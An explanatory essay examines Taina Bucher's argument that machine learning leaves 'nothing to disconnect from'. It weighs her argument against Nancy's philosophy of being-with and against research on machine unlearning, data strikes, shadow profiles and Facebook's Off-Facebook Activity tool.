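# Taina Bucher's "Nothing to disconnect from?": machine learning and the limits of opting out

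## What was Bucher's essay responding to?

"Nothing to disconnect from? Being singular plural in an age of machine learning" is an eight-page essay by Taina Bucher, a media scholar at the University of Oslo, published in 2020 in the journal *Media, Culture & Society*. It is about digital disconnection, which means deliberately limiting or ending one's use of digital devices, platforms or services. For example, people book a phone-free holiday, mute notifications, buy a handset that only makes calls, or delete a Facebook account. Bucher asks whether any of this puts a person out of reach of systems that run on data about everybody, and her answer is close to no. The following account of her argument is based on the essay's abstract and other scholars' published descriptions of it.

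The machine learning of the subtitle is a way of building software in which engineers give a program many past examples instead of writing out the rules for a decision. The program finds patterns in the examples and applies them to new cases. Suppose a streaming service has the viewing records of a million subscribers, and most of those who finished two crime series went on to finish a third. The service will now recommend the third to a subscriber who has just finished the first two, although she has told it nothing about that series. The prediction combines two facts about her with a pattern in strangers' behaviour, and Bucher is concerned with the strangers' part. The examples come from datafication, which means turning people's activities and relations into data for analysis.

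### Friends as data

Before writing about disconnection, Bucher studied how platforms keep people taking part. For *If... Then*, Bucher (2018) drew on field observations and fifty-five interviews to examine Facebook's news feed, users' everyday dealings with algorithms, and Scandinavian newsrooms. She argues that an algorithm's power comes from the way software, users and businesses together determine what people see and whom they deal with, so nobody can identify that power by reading the code. She calls the result "programmed sociality", meaning friendships and other ties that a platform's software helps to arrange.

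Two findings from the book are relevant to withdrawal. Cao (2019), in *Taina Bucher, If . . . Then*, a review of the book, reports that Bucher examined her own news feed and found that Facebook gave more visibility to updates likely to draw engagement. This penalises people who post little, because their friends stop seeing their updates. Bucher calls this the threat of invisibility. She also found that users form theories about what the algorithm rewards, and that some comply while others resist. Either way, their behaviour feeds back into the system and changes it.

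Bucher's more important finding comes from Facebook's patent applications. One from 2010 describes how to target advertising at members who have supplied too little personal information, by choosing advertisements based on what their friends have revealed. The patent calls this "guilt by association". Under such a scheme, withholding information does little to hinder the company, because the connections on a network carry as much information as the people they join. Bucher concludes that users cannot escape this logic. However, a patent application only shows what engineers designed and wanted to protect, and Facebook may not have run the system as described. The patent also deals with members who disclose little, not with people who have left or never joined.

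The book left the idea somewhat undeveloped. Cao complained that programmed sociality opens the argument but hardly features in the case studies. In another review, *If … Then*, McDowell-Naylor (2019) found comparatively little on what algorithmic power means for democracies. The 2020 essay can be read as returning to the first of these gaps by asking what cutting one's own tie achieves if a platform gets its information about people through their ties.

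### The claim and its target

Bucher's essay challenges the view of disconnection as a voluntary and empowering refusal. *Discourses on disconnectivity and the right to disconnect* (Hesselberth, 2017) traces how this view developed in research. In the 1990s, scholars and policy makers worried about a digital divide and treated people who did not use computers as lacking money, skill or nerve. Later researchers objected that a person may simply choose not to use a technology. More recent work went further and described non-use as empowerment or resistance, one lifestyle decision among others. Critics of this last step included Laura Portwood-Stacer, who had already called public Facebook refusal "conspicuous non-consumption", a display that aligns the refuser with people privileged enough to do without.

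Bucher's objection is different because it would apply even to a refuser with no privilege and no audience. Other scholars describe it in weaker or stronger terms. Treré, Natale and colleagues (2020), in *The limits and boundaries of digital disconnection*, their editorial to the themed section that carried the essay, make the mild claim that datafication and predictive analytics make it difficult to abstain from platforms or opt out of them. (To opt out is to refuse to use a service or to have one's data collected or used.) Natale and Treré (2020), in *Vinyl won't save us*, credit Bucher with showing that every disconnection from online platforms is partial, because people produce data passively as well as actively. Pohl, Wessel and vom Brocke (2025), in *Disconnecting in a Digital World*, drop the question mark from her title and take her to mean that full disconnection is an illusion.

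These are three different theses. Leaving can be difficult but still possible, and leaving partially may be well worth it, since someone who deletes an account at least stops supplying new posts. Bucher's stronger claim that there is "nothing to disconnect from" depends on the philosophical half of the essay, where she draws on Jean-Luc Nancy's view that to exist is always to exist with others. The editors describe this part as a radical rethinking of individuality and collectivity. On Nancy's view, presumably, there is no self-contained individual who could disconnect.

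Scholars had doubts about opting out before Bucher's essay appeared in 2020. Hesselberth's article centres on a paradox, "no disconnectivity without connectivity". It is partly conceptual, since only people who are connected, or whom others expect to be, can disconnect. A farmer without a smartphone in 1950 was not disconnecting from anything. The paradox is also practical, because people who want out often have to connect more. Some of the writers Hesselberth surveys recommend obfuscation, or feeding a system false or ambiguous data, which takes time, skill and continued use. Others discuss two artworks of 2009 that let people stage the "suicide" of their Facebook profile using Facebook's own design. Hesselberth finds the same paradox in French labour law, which since January 2017 has instructed employers and employees to reach an agreement on a right to disconnect without making that right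 binding. She fears that people now have to bargain over hours that used to be plainly free. A current example is r/NoSurf, a large online community devoted to spending less time online, discussed in *Connect to disconnect* (*New Media & Society*, 2025).

Still, Hesselberth reaches a different conclusion from Bucher. She disputes the claim that the culture of connectivity has "no outside", arguing that the wish to disconnect marks a limit of that culture and helps people imagine ways of living beyond it. For her, the gesture of disconnecting can matter even when it fails technically. Her paradox also concerns the effort a person must make to leave. Machine learning adds a problem that this effort can't remove, which is that other people keep supplying data.

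### Unequal connection and the uses of refusal

Bucher's essay appeared in the themed section with two other essays and an editorial. Treré and colleagues drafted the editorial in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, as lockdowns pushed work and social life online. They saw two limits in how people talked about disconnection. First, writers tended to imagine an educated, well-off Westerner with too much connection, while millions of people elsewhere have poor service or none, or lose it by government order. Second, connectivity also involves people who are not connected. Someone can quit social networks, buy a basic phone and still appear in a friend's uploaded photograph or in a government database. Bucher's essay addresses this second limit.

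Merlyna Lim (2020) takes up the inequality in *The politics and perils of dis/connection in the Global South*. She opens with West Papua, where protests broke out in August 2019 over the police's racial abuse of Papuan students. The Indonesian government sent in more than 6,000 police and soldiers, slowed the internet and then cut it off on 21 August. Full service returned on 11 September. Lim cites the campaign group Access Now, which counted at least 192 shutdowns worldwide in 2018, mostly in the Global South. She asks whether there is any room for voluntary disconnection in such places.

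Lim's other main case is the Uyghurs, a Muslim minority in north-western China. After ethnic conflict in 2009, the government shut down the region's internet for ten months. As mobile networks and cheap smartphones then spread, Uyghurs began using the messaging platform WeChat, where for a while censors could not decode their Arabic script. From 2016 the authorities tracked activity on WeChat and combined it with data from surveillance cameras, facial recognition and biometric scanning. They could detain someone over a digital trace linking them to a person accused of unauthorised religious practice. Lim calls this interplay of connecting people and cutting them off "dis/connection", and considers it a far more sophisticated form of repression than a blackout.

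Lim and Bucher agree that the individual's free choice is the wrong place to start. The Uyghur case even resembles the Facebook patent, except that the result is detention rather than an advertisement. West Papua, however, makes Bucher's title hard to take literally. Papuans used their connection to tell outsiders what was happening to them, and losing it left them more vulnerable. Lim and Bucher can both be right if we distinguish access to a network from presence in other people's data. A blackout removes people's access but leaves the records about them in place. Bucher's title blurs this distinction. Lim also leaves more room for resistance. She holds that repression is never absolute, and points to movements such as the Tunisian uprising and Malaysia's Bersih, whose members moved between online and offline channels and could hide from the authorities while staying visible to one another.

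The third essay is about what refusal is good for. Natale and Treré observe that technology companies have learned to sell disconnection. Apple promoted its 2015 watch as relief from the smartphone, and Camp Grounded, a detox summer camp, promised guests that they would "disconnect to reconnect". Many of those guests, they write, came from a tech elite and returned refreshed to the same hyper-connected jobs. This is escapism, and it leaves datafication unchanged. Bucher agrees with them up to this point.

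They disagree with her, or at least with the stronger readings of her, by keeping disconnection as a political tool. They argue that it works when combined with closer technical involvement, which they call "disconnection-through-engagement". Activists practise it when they leave a corporate platform for their own media, or for leaflets and public squares, and hackers do so when they change a platform to suit other needs. The third example is anonymity, through tools such as Tor and virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide where a person's internet traffic comes from. Here they cite Bucher directly: because every disconnection is partial, people need something that disrupts data collection itself.

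That step is shaky, because Tor can keep a website from tying a visit to a particular person, which reduces the data on that person, but it doesn't affect what friends upload or the patterns a system has already found in millions of other people. Natale and Treré anticipate the complaint that only experts can use such tools, and reply that large numbers of people in China use VPNs. But those users are getting around censorship and state firewalls to connect to more of the internet. The example is decent evidence that ordinary people can manage the tools, but it does little to show that the tools limit data collection.

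### A short essay in a growing field

Later surveys tend to group Bucher's essay with work on the impossibility of disconnection. Lomborg and Ytre-Arne (2021) do so in their introduction to a special issue, *Advancing digital disconnection research*, where they also include Hesselberth's article. The label fits Bucher better than Hesselberth, who argued against the idea of "no outside". Lomborg and Ytre-Arne also suggest that the field could study how disconnection intersects with surveillance and datafication. Bucher had connected these topics a year earlier, so her essay seems not to have had much influence on the field's agenda by then.

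It has not obviously done so since, although the field has grown quickly. *Studying digital disconnection* (Altmaier, Kratel and colleagues, 2024) mapped 138 articles of empirical research. Pohl and colleagues cite Bucher when they grant that companies may go on extracting data while a phone lies untouched, and that even apps for limiting screen time collect data on their users. They then turn to how people disconnect from mobile devices in everyday life. Drawing on 12 interviews and 5 observations, they find that where people are and where they put the phone matter a good deal. Elsewhere they cite Bucher among writers who think most of us are "tethered" to our devices. That point is about habit, and her point about data would still hold if a person broke the habit completely.

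Much of the research from 2025 and 2026 still treats disconnection as a personal matter. The definition that Pohl and colleagues borrow from an earlier review lists six things people may hope to improve for themselves by disconnecting, including productivity, social interactions, psychological well-being and privacy. *Disconnect to Recharge* (2025) uses experience sampling, in which participants report repeatedly on their daily lives, to relate moments of disconnection to well-being. *Unplugging Beyond the Workplace* (2025) presents digital detox as intentional time away from devices in search of a sustainable balance. Mennes, Lemahieu and colleagues (2026) widen the focus from the person to the family in their review of the research, but well-being and ill-being are still among their key terms.

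Other work treats disconnection as a collective matter. *From Resistance to Privilege* (Bindi, 2026) sorted 432 contributions into seven thematic clusters and found disconnection presented as both a collective issue and a performative act. *For the Moment, I Am Not Scrolling* reviews a book in which Adi Kuntsman and Esperanza Miyake want researchers to stop dwelling on individual habits and challenge "compulsory digitality", the arrangement of social and economic life that requires people to be online. *The Digital Backlash and the Paradoxes of Disconnection* (Albris, Fast and colleagues, 2024) considers phone-free schools and right-to-disconnect rules alongside mindful use and the detox industry. Unlike a personal detox, such rules bind whole classrooms and workplaces, but they still regulate only when and where people use their devices. A pupil who hands in her phone at the school gate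 remains in whatever data her friends and family have already supplied.

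## How does Nancy's philosophy support the claim?

Bucher's claim that there is "nothing to disconnect from" is about what a person is, as well as who supplies the data. The supply of data is a practical problem that somebody might solve, since the pupil's friends and relatives could, in principle, delete everything they have uploaded about her. To support the larger claim, Bucher turns to Jean-Luc Nancy (1940–2021), a French philosopher at Strasbourg who spent much of his career asking what people mean when they say "we".

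### From lost community to being-with

Nancy became famous in the early 1980s with *The Inoperative Community*, a study of nostalgia that Ignaas Devisch summarises in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean-Luc Nancy*. Nancy argues that Western thinkers keep telling the same story, in which people once lived in a close and harmonious community, modern society broke it up into selfish individuals, and the cure is to restore the old ties or build new ones like them. The lost community may be the natural family, the Athenian city, the Roman Republic or the first Christians. Nancy thinks this community never existed, though every age has mourned it.

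Longing for a perfectly harmonious community is harmless as a daydream but dangerous as a political programme, because the community then has to decide who spoils the harmony. Nancy calls the wish for a closed, undivided identity "immanentism". He finds it in nations that guard their purity and in the socialist states of Eastern Europe, which promised to end all alienation between people. The digital detox industry appeals to a milder form of this wish when it claims that people used to have real contact, that screens took it away, and that a weekend offline will bring it back. Nancy's philosophy gives reason to distrust that claim even without considering machine learning.

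Nancy takes from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger the idea of being-with, the claim that to exist is always to exist with others rather than as a separate individual. The short reference entry *Ontology* explains this debt with Heidegger's own example of a tailor's workshop. The shears on the table refer to the cutting of garments, and just as directly to the people the garments must fit. Even when the tailor works alone at midnight, his customers are present in the chalk marks and the length of a sleeve. The workshop would not make sense without them, and he could not be a tailor before he had some relation to people who wear clothes. Devisch (2006), in *The Sense of Being(-)With Jean-Luc Nancy*, extends the point to solitude, arguing that even a supposedly self-enclosed person is not absolutely alone, since that would require being alone in being alone.

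Nancy breaks with Heidegger over politics and over the meaning of "with". Heidegger described being-with as a feature of every human life, but he went on to claim that only a true German community could lead to a proper existence, and he put his thought at the service of National Socialism. For Nancy, this abandons the original insight, because being-with does not depend on a common race or identity. According to *Ontology*, Heidegger also tended to picture either separate individuals side by side or a "We" that acts as a single subject. Nancy rejects both pictures. He takes "with" to be simply the presence of many unique beings to one another, which requires no bridge between them and no shared substance.

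In *Being Singular Plural* (2000), first published in French in 1996, Nancy gives the mature version of his view that being is always being-with. "I" does not come before "we", but the group does not come first either, because in Nancy's view the "with" and the beings it relates arise together. He calls beings "singular plural" because each is unique but none exists apart from the others. Nancy describes people as exposed to each other, without a pre-existing group to shelter them, and he means this exposure to preserve the "I" and its freedom.

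### A reconstruction of Bucher's argument

In the abstract, Bucher states her conclusion and treats the fact that we cannot escape other people as an opening for ethics. The steps below are a reconstruction that fills the gaps in the abstract with Nancy's philosophy and Bucher's earlier work on platforms. She may have connected these ideas differently.

1. To exist is to exist with others. Nobody is first a complete self and then related to other people.
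2. Machine learning works on relations among many people, and not on one person's data alone.
3. So there is no separate self who could withdraw, and no outside, free of others, to withdraw to.
4. An ethics of connection begins at this point. Since nobody can get away from other people, the question is how to live with them well.

The problem is the move to step 3. Nancy's philosophy alone implies that there is no separate self, and if that is true now, it was also true in 1950, before people had online profiles. The claim that there is no outside is ambiguous. It could mean that nobody can stand outside all relation to others, which Nancy does hold. It could also mean that nobody can get beyond the reach of data systems, but being-with implies nothing about that. A tailor who closes his shop for good still exists with others in Nancy's sense, even though he no longer takes his customers'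 measurements.

Nancy himself seems to have distinguished technical interconnection from being-with. *Undoing Networks* (Karppi, Stäheli and colleagues, 2021) quotes a piece from February 2020 in which he answers the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's criticism of pandemic measures. He describes a world in which "technical interconnections of all kinds" are reaching "a hitherto unknown intensity". Technical interconnection can therefore grow, but being-with presumably cannot, since on Nancy's account there was never any less of it.

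The argument is easier to defend if it relies less on Nancy. Perhaps he only undermines the idea of the self that made leaving look easy, without proving that leaving is impossible. People who imagine the self as separate from others expect closing an account to restore that separation, and Nancy gives them a reason to drop that expectation. How far a particular person can escape a particular system remains an empirical question about what the system can predict from other people's data.

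### Shared traits

Even this smaller role assumes that the relations in a data set have something to do with the relations Nancy describes. There is good reason to doubt this, because Nancy's "with" does not rest on anything people have in common. In *Jean-Luc Nancy: A Negative Politics?*, Wagner calls it empty, meaning that no shared history, interests, language or convictions define this community, which is just the fact that several beings are near one another.

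A learning system depends on people having things in common. The subscriber who has finished two crime series gets her recommendation because she resembles others who finished them. Machine learning is much closer to a clothing factory than to a tailor, though it has far more sizes, many of them unnamed. The factory takes thousands of measurements, works out a range of sizes, and treats each buyer as an instance of a size. The crime viewers are nothing like a nationalist movement, since they don't know each other and tell no story about a common origin. But the system still groups them by resemblance, which Nancy leaves out of being-with.

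Bucher's best reply is probably to accept the mismatch between the two kinds of relation and treat it as a criticism of machine learning rather than of her use of Nancy. She could argue that these systems depend on there being many different people and then misrepresent them by treating one as a substitute for another. *‘We Must Become What We Are’* (Morin, 2015) explains that Nancy objects to something similar, "general equivalence", a condition in which things circulate and are exchanged so freely that their differences disappear, along with meaningful coexistence. A prediction that uses strangers' records in place of a person's own looks like a case of it.

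However, the reply implies that there is something to disconnect from. If sorting people by shared traits covers up the way they really exist together, then someone who can't leave other people behind might still want to leave the sorting. Nothing in Nancy's philosophy shows that this sorting is inescapable, so any obstacle to leaving it would have to come from how the systems work.

### What being-with can condemn

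Karppi, in the introduction to *Undoing Networks*, lists Bucher among writers who criticise exploitative data practices. But if being-with holds everywhere and always, it cannot by itself tell us which practices are exploitative, because it is true of good and bad systems alike. A hospital might train a program on thousands of scans to spot tumours. That program and the surveillance of Uyghurs that Lim describes both involve people who exist with others, and both draw conclusions about one person from data about many.

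Morin's reading of Nancy contains the strongest answer to this. She quotes his statement that "there is no difference between the ethical and the ontological" (ontology being the study of what it is to exist). Nancy holds that community is given to people with their existence, so they cannot lose it, but that it is also a task. Morin resolves this apparent contradiction through the idea of decision. Nancy thinks that every being exists with others, including roses and stones, but that only humans can close off their exposure to others. A nation that declares itself pure still exists with its neighbours and minorities, but it acts as if it did not. People can therefore judge laws, institutions and presumably data systems by whether they keep that exposure open or shut it down.

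Devisch adds that Nancy places an ontological responsibility before any legal, political or moral one. On this view, people are answerable for the world they share before anyone writes a rule about it. This makes somewhat more concrete Bucher's idea that our inability to escape others is an opening for ethics. Someone who believes she has left a platform completely may feel that what it does to its remaining users is no longer her concern. If she can never be wholly separate from them, she loses that excuse. This attractive feature of the argument holds even if leaving turns out to be technically quite easy.

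Nancy's philosophy is an imprecise way to judge systems, though. It gives a clear reason to condemn the Uyghur case, because the authorities detained people for their connections and so directly punished exposure to others. The hospital case is harder. Its program also ignores most of what makes each patient unique and looks for what her scan has in common with other scans, which is why it can help her. If treating people as comparable is wrong, then the hospital is also doing wrong. Separating the two cases requires appealing to benefit, coercion, fairness or some other value, and the judgment then rests mostly on those values.

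### Does the ontology yield a politics?

Scholars of Nancy have argued over a more general form of this problem since at least the 1990s. Wagner discusses two critics. One of them, Andrew Norris, accepts Nancy's attack on totalitarianism but finds nothing in his work to guide people who have to make political decisions. Nancy describes such decisions as ungrounded, but Norris replies that people always choose norms in light of others they are already committed to. He argues that calling the choice groundless makes politics seem arbitrary and may even help make it so.

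Todd May objects that Nancy's view cannot be defended on its own terms. A group would adopt Nancy's idea of community because its members hold strong values that oppose totalitarianism. But Nancy distrusts communities founded on any strong values. May concludes that the view could disarm people who are trying to resist totalitarianism.

Wagner grants much of this. In his reading, *Being Singular Plural* and the work around it yield "a merely negative imperative" to resist exclusion and insist on the equal inclusion of everyone. He is more hopeful about two essays from 2000, in which Nancy gives politics the definite job of regulating justice, which means dealing with power, while leaving art, religion, science and the rest of life room to go their own ways. Politics no longer expresses a people's identity in these essays. Still, Wagner admits that Nancy does not make clear how to do justice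 in a concrete struggle over power.

Morin, who is more sympathetic, similarly reports that Nancy explicitly declines to propose an "other politics". Nancy wants politics to open a space with room for everyone, and he describes the struggle for such a world as first of all a struggle of thought. Morin denies that this makes Nancy passive, because for Nancy thinking is a way of acting in the world. Devisch likewise calls the consequences "most concrete", but the main one he names is resistance to any fusion of people into a single whole.

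The negative imperative is of limited use to Bucher. "Include everyone equally" could support an activist who wants to stop a credit score from shutting out a poor neighbourhood, but it could equally support a company that wants more data on that neighbourhood because its model performs badly there. Wagner also raises the possibility that no political project follows from being-with, and that the best available politics is a liberal one that coordinates individual freedoms in the most modest way. He notes that Nancy concedes this. The possibility is awkward for anyone who hopes to get from Nancy to a politics beyond the individual. If it is true, a person could accept everything Nancy holds about the self and still want each individual to have a legal right to refuse.

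### The bias towards networks

Urs Stäheli, a sociologist in Hamburg, raises a different worry, that theorists may favour connection from the start. In *Undoing Networks*, a lecture with the same title as the book, he observed that many social theories have a "normative bias toward networking" (Stäheli, 2022). His examples are Niklas Luhmann's systems theory, Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari's image of the rhizome (a root system that spreads without a centre), and actor-network theory, which describes society as links among people and things.

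He makes the fuller case in his chapter of the 2021 book. Once people accept that being human means living through relationships, he argues, they feel obliged to look after those relationships and keep improving the tools for making them. They can then debate whether a tool is healthy or efficient, but they no longer question connection itself. Detox camps and social media companies agree on this, since each offers a better way to connect. Kate Losse, one of Facebook's first employees and later its critic, recalled how hard it was to object to the company's mission: "What's wrong with connecting people? Nothing, right?"

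Stäheli looks for an alternative in the sociology of around 1900. Psychologists of the time treated shyness as a disorder, but Gabriel Tarde, who thought that society was based on imitation, had some sympathy for the shy. Tarde distinguished people who do not imitate others because they never meet them from people who are in contact with others and still do not imitate them. He saw the second case as a peculiar kind of social relation. Stäheli builds on this to ask whether people can be present to one another without interacting. He calls such practices the undoing of networks. They take place inside networks, as when a company sets hours in which nobody may send messages. He wants them to be a collective effort, because advice on self-care leaves individuals to blame for being too connected.

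Stäheli does not criticize Nancy, but his complaint seems to apply even more strongly to Nancy's philosophy. If being itself is being-with, the sociologists' habitual bias becomes a law of existence. Withdrawal then looks like a misunderstanding of one's own nature, and Bucher's title could give readers the impression that refusal is confused.

Nancy answers this well by denying that "with" means a link. He calls it "at once both more and less than 'relation' or 'bond'". Two customers whose coats hang side by side on the tailor's rail are with each other in his sense, even if they never meet. Being-with therefore creates no duty to make contact, and it comes close to the presence without interaction that Stäheli is looking for. But if distance and silence are complete ways of existing with others, so is life without a Facebook account. Disconnecting then changes how people are with one another,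 possibly for the better, and Bucher's claim becomes only that nobody can disconnect from other people as such.

This answer is also in some tension with the one Morin's reading allows. She derives an ethics from being-with by having Nancy treat closing oneself off as the thing that can go wrong, whereas clearing him of Stäheli's charge requires treating withdrawal as perfectly acceptable. Both can be true if only some withdrawals close people off. Nancy's examples of closure are mostly nations and regimes guarding an identity, which suggests that he would not count shyness or a deleted account. But he offers no test for the cases in between. Parents who keep every picture of their children off the internet may be protecting them from being sorted by strangers, or they may be trying to restore a private family circle of the kind that Nancy thinks never existed.

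## Can one person withdraw from a system that learns from everyone?

Keeping their children's pictures off the internet may achieve all of what parents want or almost none of it, depending on their goal. Withdrawal can mean that a person stops using a service, that the service stops recording her, that engineers leave her records out of the training data (the examples from which they build a model), or that no one uses the finished model to judge her any longer. "Nothing to disconnect from" could be a claim about any of these.

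A person who can manage without a service can stop using it and delete her account. She then stops creating records by posting and clicking, though friends and businesses may continue to supply records about her. A model already trained on her records stays the same unless someone changes it. An organization can also use a model to judge her even if the model wasn't trained on her records. A bank, for example, can run its model on anyone who applies for a loan.

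### Deleting one borrower

A hypothetical lender has records of 1,000 past borrowers who changed address often. Of these, 800 defaulted, so the lender's model gives anyone who moves often a default probability of 0.80. One of the 800 then persuades the lender to delete her record and rebuild the model. The new probability is based on 799 defaults among 999 people, which is 0.7998. If she applies again and the lender can see that she moves often, she gets this score, which is only 0.0002 lower than before, even though her record is no longer in the training data.

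Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) make a more general version of this point in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*. They argue that researchers use the term "machine unlearning" for two different ways of trying to remove something from a trained model without rebuilding it from scratch. What they call untraining removes the influence of particular records, so that the model behaves as if engineers had trained it without them. They reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole pattern or concept, including whatever the model learned about it from other records.

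A person who asks a company to delete her data is asking for untraining. In the loan example, perfect untraining produces the model that predicts 799/999. To spare her that prediction, the lender would have to make the model unlearn the link between moving and default, and removing her record doesn't do that.

People with unusual records are an exception. Triantafillou and colleagues use a standard measure of memorisation, which is the probability that a model predicts a record correctly when trained on all the data, minus that probability when the record is left out. The difference is close to zero for a typical record and large for an unusual one. Suppose only three past borrowers moved often and kept bees for a living, and two of them defaulted. Deleting one of those two lowers the predicted probability of default for the next such borrower from 0.67 to 0.50. Memorisation can also let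 attackers extract training data from a model, which gives unusual people a second reason to want their records removed.

All this depends on deletion, which often works badly in large models. In *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) invented 60 people, each with 24 images and a set of facts, and trained vision-language models (which handle pictures as well as text) on them. They then tried seven existing methods for removing five of the people. In one mid-sized model, the most selective method cut correct answers to direct questions about the five from 99 to 45 percent, while the model still answered 94 percent correctly about the other 55. But when the researchers asked the model to piece the five together from relationships and other clues, it succeeded 76 percent of the time, up from 71 percent before the removal.

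Another method erased nearly everything the model had learned about the five and about everyone else. The best compromise came in a larger model, where one method brought most scores for the five close to those of a model trained without data about them, but the larger model also lost more than a third of its correct answers to direct questions about the others. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that selective forgetting is possible but that most methods involve trade-offs between practicality, completeness and robustness.

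### Leaving together

A group of borrowers can change the lender's decisions, even though a single borrower can't. If *k* defaulters withdraw their data, the predicted risk of default for everyone who moves often becomes (800 − *k*)/(1,000 − *k*). If 400 withdraw, it falls to 400/600, or about 0.67, and a lender that refuses anyone above 0.70 would have to start approving them.

However, this depends heavily on who leaves. If 400 borrowers leave at random, about 320 will have defaulted and 80 will have repaid, so the prediction stays at 480/600, or 0.80. If 100 of those who repaid delete their data instead, it rises to 800/900, or about 0.89, which hurts frequent movers who apply later. Even then, leaving only makes the model wrong, because the group's real default rate hasn't changed. The leavers do gain bargaining power, since the lender now has a worse model and a reason to negotiate.

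Researchers call this kind of coordinated withdrawal a data strike. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) discusses it alongside "data levers", ways for the public to gain power over platforms through the data it supplies. It also covers algorithmic collective action, in which users coordinate the data they give a system. Experiments in this literature show that coordinated users can get a model to associate a signal they planted with an outcome they want.

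*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) describes a simulation that used data from the book site Goodreads and was inspired by readers on TikTok who organised to interact more with marginalised authors' work. Such coordination significantly improved the simulated recommendations for readers with niche tastes. It can also benefit a platform whose recommender maximises engagement, because the readers interact more than their own preferences would lead them to. The participants stay and act together, so these experiments are closer to Natale and Treré's "disconnection-through-engagement" than to quitting. They don't show how large a strike would have to be to hurt a real platform.

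### What friends and strangers give away

The borrower might do better to hide that she moves often than to delete her old record. If the lender can't see how often she moves, it may have to use the default rate for all its borrowers, say 0.10. Hiding her moves won't work if the lender can learn about them from somebody else. Information that a company holds or infers about a person from data that others supplied is called a shadow profile.

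The computational social scientist David Garcia tested whether a platform could build such profiles of people who had never joined. In *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks* (2017), he used data from a defunct social network to check, at each stage of its growth, whether members' data and contact lists would have predicted the sexual orientation and relationship status of people who had not yet joined. They would have, and the predictions improved as the network grew and as more members shared their contacts, with the two effects multiplying each other.

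An earlier study of the same network, Friendster, indicates how accurate such predictions are. Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer (2014), in *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon*, used 3,431,335 public profiles and treated people who joined late as non-users. In a scenario where 60 percent of people had joined and 90 percent of those had shared their contacts, the program correctly classified the sexual orientation of 52 percent of the non-users with at least one friend who had joined. Nearly half of the members who stated their interests were heterosexual men, so a program that guessed "heterosexual man" every time might not have done much worse.

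The average also hides differences between groups. Sarigol and colleagues ran a separate test on members who had not disclosed their sexual orientation. As more of the other members disclosed theirs, predictions improved twelve times as fast for gay men as for heterosexual men, but hardly improved for gay women.

These studies show what a platform could do, but Garcia told Science News, in *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice*, that his results do not mean platforms are creating shadow profiles of people who avoid social media. There is firmer evidence that companies have held contact details that other people supplied. Sarigol and colleagues cite press reports of a 2013 Facebook bug, which revealed that the company was storing members' phone numbers and outside email addresses gathered from other members' contact lists.

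Garcia, Goel and colleagues (2018), in *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network*, studied a live network. They sampled 1,017 Twitter users and found locations for 630. For each of these users, they looked only at friends who had joined Twitter earlier and had used its phone app, which the researchers took to mean that the friends had shared their contacts. They then predicted the user's location as the most common city among those friends. The median error was 68.7 km, compared with 6,308.9 km for predictions from randomly chosen users, and the predicted city was correct in 32 percent of cases. But the researchers identified friends by the messages a person sent after joining, so they had to assume that these people were already in each other's contact lists, when some may have met on Twitter.

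In *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017) collected the posts of 927 Twitter users and of the 15 people each user mentioned most. From these they estimated predictability, the highest share of a user's next words that any program could in principle guess. It averaged 53 percent using the user's own past posts, and about the same using the posts of eight or nine contacts. Extrapolating to more contacts, they estimated a limit of 61 percent from contacts alone and 64 percent from contacts and the user together. A platform might therefore be able to predict the words of someone who had deleted her account with about 95 percent of the accuracy it could achieve if it also had her posts.

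The 95 percent figure compares two theoretical limits on guessing words, and is not a success rate for guessing someone's politics or debts. When Bagrow and colleagues replaced the real contacts with random users, the limit was still 51.2 percent. By the same arithmetic, strangers provide 80 percent of the achievable accuracy. Much of what contacts seem to reveal about a person is therefore common English phrases and the topics everyone is discussing that week. Her real friends raise the 51.2 percent limit by about ten points, and Bagrow and colleagues note that this information can become outdated. People change, and her friends may write differently once she is no longer there to talk to.

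Data from strangers can help predict a person's movements as well as her words. *Contrasting social and non-social sources of predictability in human mobility* reports that data from a person's social ties can provide up to 94 percent of the predictability of her movements, and data from strangers who visit the same places at similar times can provide up to 85 percent. This is good support for Bucher's emphasis on strangers, although if a person's movements are hard to predict to begin with, 85 percent of that predictability may still be low. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, describes a comparison by Chen and colleagues, based on nearly 6,000 active Twitter users, in which three such strangers together gave a predictability of only 19.6 percent.

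Researchers who measure the risks of anonymised data often assume the opposite. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) states the principle that a dataset cannot compromise the privacy of people who are not in it, but adds that this strictly holds only if those people are independent of the people in the dataset. If Mary is in the data and Nate is not, but their records would be identical, hers will improve a prediction about him. The paper treats this as a small correction, which is reasonable when few people outside the dataset would have the same record as someone in it. Independence is a poor assumption in a social network, where friends resemble each other and list each other's phone numbers.

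### Facebook's tool for disconnecting

Other people can also hand over a person's actual records, which makes inference unnecessary. Researchers call this interdependent privacy, and *IDP-Bench* (2026) gives the Cambridge Analytica scandal as a well-known example. The company used a Facebook app to collect data from people who had agreed to take a survey, and from their friends, who had not. *Detrimental network effects in privacy* models how many profiles such an app can reach. It estimates that 270,000 installations would have reached 68.0 million American profiles, close to the 70.6 million that Facebook later reported. That is about 250 profiles per installation, and none of those friends could have prevented the collection by refusing the app themselves.

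Businesses also send records to Facebook. When someone looks at a backpack in an online shop that uses Facebook's software, the shop can report the visit to Facebook, which matches it to her account and shows her backpack ads. In August 2019 Facebook introduced a tool called Off-Facebook Activity, which lets users see a summary of these reports and disconnect them from their accounts. Karppi examines the tool in a later chapter of *Undoing Networks*.

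A user can clear the whole history or choose particular businesses, and can turn off the link for the future. Clearing the history separates the data from the user's account but does not delete it, and Facebook can still use it to tell businesses how their websites and advertisements are performing. The user sees as many advertisements as before, but they are less personal. In the loan example, this would be like the lender crossing out the borrower's name but keeping her row in the table, where it could presumably still contribute to a pattern.

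Facebook also left data sharing on by default and put the control in the privacy settings, where many people would never find it. Karppi connects this to the company's reliance on advertising, which brought in $69.7 billion of its $70.7 billion revenue in 2019. In one promotional video, a narrator warns that if advertisements stop being relevant, businesses will stop paying for them and there will be "no more free web". Facebook's parent company, Meta, has since renamed the tool "Your activity off Meta technologies".

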